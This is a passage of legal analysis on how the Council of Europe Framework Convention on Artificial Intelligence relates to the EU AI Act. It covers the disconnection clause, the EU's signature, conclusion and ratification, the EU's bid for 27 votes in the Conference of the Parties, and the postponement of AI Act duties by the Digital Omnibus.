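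Article 22 lets a Party give wider protection than the Convention requires, which resolves cases where the AI Act is stricter than the Convention. If the Act became weaker, Article 22 would allow Sweden to keep a documentation duty but would not require it to. EU law might also prevent Sweden from adding requirements to those in the Act.

The object-and-purpose limit addresses weaker rules, but only loosely. Article 1 defines the aim as making activities involving AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The Explanatory Report states that the Convention is not meant to create new human rights and that Parties have some flexibility in how they carry it out. An EU rule that left claimants with no means of contesting an AI-assisted decision would probably go against the Convention's aim. Dropping one kind of record might not, if claimants could still get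 the information they needed another way.

The duty to other Parties gives better protection because, even if EU states excused one another from keeping the records, Sweden would still owe that duty to the United Kingdom.

The Convention also sets fewer firm standards than the zero draft did, so there are fewer that EU rules could fall below. The negotiators dropped the proposed bans on biometric identification by public authorities and on social scoring. Article 16(4) instead requires each Party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations lowered the concrete level of protection, but argues that the treaty's more abstract approach to risk does not necessarily make its obligations weaker than the AI Act's.

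Stoyanova argues that the Convention and the AI Act should each inform the reading of the other, and cites Article 27(2) as acknowledging a special relationship between them. That approach works better within the EU than outside it. It draws on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which concerns rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties", and the AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom or the United States.

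De Conca argues in *Retroactive Implementation* that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for carrying out the Convention in the EU. In De Conca's view, product safety law should deal with hazards that technical and procedural measures can control, so it is poorly suited to human rights. That objection would stand even without Article 27, but it makes the object-and-purpose limit more important, because an agency could complete every procedure in the Act and still treat claimants unfairly.

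Parona (2025) sees the Convention and the EU's AI Act as complementary in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*. In *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, AlgorithmWatch and other groups that observed the negotiations urged the EU not to delay the treaty because of its own talks on the Act. They also wanted the two to complement each other, as separate frameworks with different purposes. Article 27(2) is compatible with that position if EU states use the Act to carry out the Convention and fill any gaps with other laws. The clause would be harder to defend if they treated compliance with the Act as sufficient by definition.

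No court has automatic power to decide whether an EU rule defeats the Convention's purpose. The Conference of the Parties can recommend an interpretation. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, such a recommendation is not legally binding, but Parties should take it into account in good faith. The December 2023 draft included a bracketed proposal to give the EU as many votes in the Conference as it had member states among the Parties. The final treaty omits it and has the Conference adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. If the United Kingdom believed that an EU rule defeated the Convention's purpose, it could raise the matter at the Conference or negotiate, but it could take the dispute to a tribunal only if the other side agreed.

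## The EU's signature in 2024 and the steps to conclude the treaty

By June 2024 the Convention and the AI Act both had final texts, so they could be compared directly. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), dated 26 June, the European Commission asked ministers to authorise the EU's signature and described the treaty as fully compatible with EU law. The Commission pointed out that the treaty and the Act both take their definition of an AI system from the OECD and that both exclude most research.

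The Commission listed the EU's aims in the talks: compatibility with EU law, consistency with the AI Act, a treaty of quality and added value, and wide international reach. It expected the treaty to spread "key concepts from the Union approach to AI regulation" to other countries. Compatibility was easier to achieve once the negotiators had dropped the zero draft's bans. The Commission's account does not mention the disconnection clause, although the Council's negotiating directives had called for one. This is probably because the Commission wanted the EU to join alone, which would give the clause much less effect.

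The Commission argued, as it had in 2022, that the EU could join alone because it had exclusive competence, and it could now cite an adopted law in support. It therefore proposed an "EU only" agreement rather than a "mixed" one, which the EU and its member states join together.

### Signing in Vilnius

The Council of the EU authorised signature of the convention in Decision (EU) 2024/2218 of 28 August 2024, subject to its later conclusion. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September, Eunews reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced that the AI Act "goes global". Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists the other first signatories as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Commission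 later added Montenegro to the list, but the Dutch government's treaty database dates Montenegro's signature to 5 November.

Signing did not oblige the EU or its member states, none of which signed, to apply any article of the Convention. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Lawyers generally regard this rule as customary law, which also binds organisations such as the EU.

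Every Party also has to choose whether to apply the Convention's principles to private companies. Norway declared that it would on the day it signed, but the Commission planned to leave the EU's declaration until the EU concluded the treaty.

### The terms of conclusion

On 3 June 2025, the European Commission issued its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) on concluding the treaty. Its legal basis was Article 114 TFEU, the single market power. The Commission had opposed citing that article in 2022, before the text was final. Under this legal basis, Parliament had to consent before the Council could approve the treaty by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto.

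Under the Court of Justice's test, the legal basis depends on a treaty's own main purpose and content. The Convention's declared purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its text never mentions the single market. The Commission justified using Article 114 by pointing to the Convention's overlap with the AI Act, which rests primarily on that article. The overlap is a fair argument about content but a weaker one about purpose, and relying on it leaves the Commission open to the EDPS's 2022 complaint about a "market-centric approach". Still, the Commission had few better options, because the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights.

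The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contain two draft declarations, which the Council later approved with minor wording changes. In one, the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act. Those chapters contain the treaty's principles, remedies and risk-management duties. Applying them is the more demanding of the Convention's two options for covering private companies. Ukraine chose the other option and promised "other appropriate measures".

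The second declaration applies the Convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply, "with regard to the competence of the Union", but does not list what that competence covers. Unlike the UN's law of the sea convention, the AI Convention does not require such a list, and the EU has not provided one.

Under Article 3 of the proposed decision, the EU would implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, "where applicable". The Commission's reason was that the Act fully harmonises the rules for selling and using AI systems in the EU. De Conca's objection that product safety law is poorly suited to protecting human rights applies most directly here. The Commission has a partial answer, because the other laws it lists include the EU's anti-discrimination directives and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protect rights.

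### Consent, decision and ratification

The European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees jointly tabled the *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) on 2 February. The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 11 March 2026. It gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. Under this procedure, Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but cannot amend it.

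European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Convention as a global baseline, with the AI Act and related laws setting a higher standard inside the EU. If that is right, EU rules will rarely fall below the treaty's standard. But this is a judgement about EU law as of March 2026, and the legislature can change that law.

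The Council of the European Union approved the treaty on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The decision kept the Commission's legal basis, the rule on exclusive implementation and the conclusion that "only the Union should become a party". The EU ratified it on 15 May in Chișinău, during a session of the Committee of Ministers, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June, the Council of Europe announced. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch database still listed the EU as the only one of the 21 to have ratified the treaty and gave no date for its entry into force. No EU member state was among the signatories.

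The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify. After the fifth ratification there is a three-month wait, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

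### The aim of 27 votes

A Party that joins alone would normally have one vote in the Conference of the Parties. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27, one for each member state. The Convention does not fix the number of votes, so the Conference has to settle it in its rules of procedure. It must adopt those rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, which means any Party can block the EU's request.

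The bracketed rule in the December 2023 draft counted only member states that were Parties when setting the EU's votes. That suits a mixed agreement, which member states join alongside the EU. The EU now wants the votes of its 27 member states without having them join, so the rule would give it none.

Other Parties have some reason to hesitate over giving the EU 27 votes. If all 20 other signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority on its own. If only four joined, it would hold 27 of 31. The Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret the Convention, so under simple majority voting the EU could pass a recommendation on whether its own AI rules respect the treaty's purpose. The Parties could prevent this by requiring consensus or a larger majority for such recommendations. In the EU's favour, its members already make up 27 of the Council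 of Europe's 46 states, about the same share as 27 of 47 votes.

The Council also planned for the possibility that the EU cannot get 27 votes. In that case, the Commission should propose that the EU empower its member states to join the convention alongside it. Article 2(1) TFEU allows this even in a field of exclusive EU competence. The fallback gives the EU some leverage, because if the other Parties refuse it 27 votes, 27 more states may join, each with its own vote. But it could be slow, since each of those states would have to ratify the convention.

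Member states also kept some control over how the EU would use its votes. The Council is to take part in forming every EU position, and each state may send one representative to the Conference as part of the EU's delegation.

### A clause about Parties that do not exist

The first sentence of Article 27(2) covers "Parties which are members of the European Union". As long as the EU has joined but none of its 27 member states have, there are no such Parties and the sentence has no effect. France and Germany, for example, have no obligations to each other under the Convention that the clause could disconnect, and EU law applies between them anyway. The Council of Europe's legal advisers expected something close to this in 2008, although they were thinking of a European Community that joined alongside its member states.

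| | Only the EU joins | Member states join too |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | EU law applies, without any need for the clause | The clause requires them to apply EU rules; the Convention covers the gaps |
| A British complaint about a Swedish benefits agency | The United Kingdom raises it with the EU | The United Kingdom can also raise it with Sweden |
| Norway and Iceland, if they ratify | They apply the EU rules that bind them both | No change |

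The last sentence of Article 27(2), on other Parties bound by EU rules, could still affect Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have all signed. If they ratify, they would apply among themselves whatever EU rules bind them through the EEA agreement.

It is less clear whether that sentence also covers dealings between Norway and the EU, because the EU is not a member of itself. The more natural reading is probably that Norway and the EU apply their shared rules to each other, as Norway and Sweden would. Article 27(1) may lead to the same result, because the EEA agreement is older than the Convention.

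The clause could also come to apply between member states later, through the Council's fallback or through enlargement. Montenegro, Albania and Ukraine have signed the Convention and are candidates for EU membership. If two of them ratified, joined the EU and remained Parties, Article 27(2) would apply between them. The EU would first have to decide whether its exclusive competence allowed them to stay in the treaty.

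For people outside the EU's institutions, the more important change is who is responsible for a breach. Under Article 216(2) TFEU, treaties that the EU concludes bind its member states as well as its institutions. EU law therefore requires Sweden to respect the Convention, and the Commission can take Sweden to the Court of Justice if it does not. But the United Kingdom has no treaty claim against Sweden and has to complain to the EU, which cannot directly order a Swedish benefits agency to change its procedures. If the AI Act itself were the problem, the EU could not use its own legislation as an excuse, and it would be the body able to amend the Act.

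### Matters left to member states

National security is the clearest case of a matter outside EU competence. The Council of the European Union describes national security activities as "excluded from the scope" of the Convention. That goes further than Article 3(2), which makes applying the treaty to them optional. The Council also wants the Commission not to discuss such activities in the Conference. If a British delegate asked how a French intelligence service used AI, France would not be there as a Party, and the Commission would have instructions not to answer.

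Education is a milder example. Article 20 of the AI Convention requires each Party to promote digital skills "for all segments of the population", and the Convention allows no reservation on this point. But schools are a national responsibility, and the EU can only support what governments do. The duty is loose enough that EU funding and recommendations might satisfy it. The Council also expects the member states and the Commission to cooperate in good faith.

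Article 14 requires remedies "to the extent remedies are required by" a Party's international obligations. All 27 member states belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy, but the EU does not. On a literal reading, the EU has therefore promised less under Article 14 than Sweden would have. The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar guarantee, so a claimant in Sweden would lose little. The United Kingdom, however, would have a narrower treaty obligation to rely on against the EU.

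### Implementing the treaty through a postponed law

Three months after the Council made the AI Act its main means of implementing the Convention, the EU postponed much of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It moved the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding benefit claims, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready.

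The delay does not put the EU in breach, because the Convention is not in force. But if four more signatories ratified soon and the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the EU would be bound by its duties on documentation and risk management eight months before the AI Act's matching rules applied to a benefits agency, and sixteen months before they applied to AI in products. The gap could be longer for older systems, since the Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

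Other EU law would fill part of that gap. The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and the GDPR already gives people rights over automated decisions that use their personal data. Neither requires the full risk management that the Act will impose on high-risk systems. A member state could not easily fill the rest of the gap with its own law, because the Council has decided that the Convention is to be implemented only through EU law.

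The EU could reply that the Convention sets no timetable. It requires "appropriate" measures, graduated according to risk, and each Party must submit its first report within two years of becoming a Party. If those two years run from an entry into force in April 2027, the report would be due in 2029, after both new dates. This is a reasonable defence of a short delay, but it would be less convincing if the EU postponed the duties again, because its declaration on private companies names the AI Act as the way it will keep its promise.

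The postponement also makes the drafters' removal of the "specific case" condition from the disconnection clause matter in practice. Without that condition, governments could argue that the Act's postponed duties already displace the Convention. For now, this question could arise only for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and only if they ratify the Convention and the Act binds them. It would also arise between the member states if the dispute over votes led them to join before August 2028.
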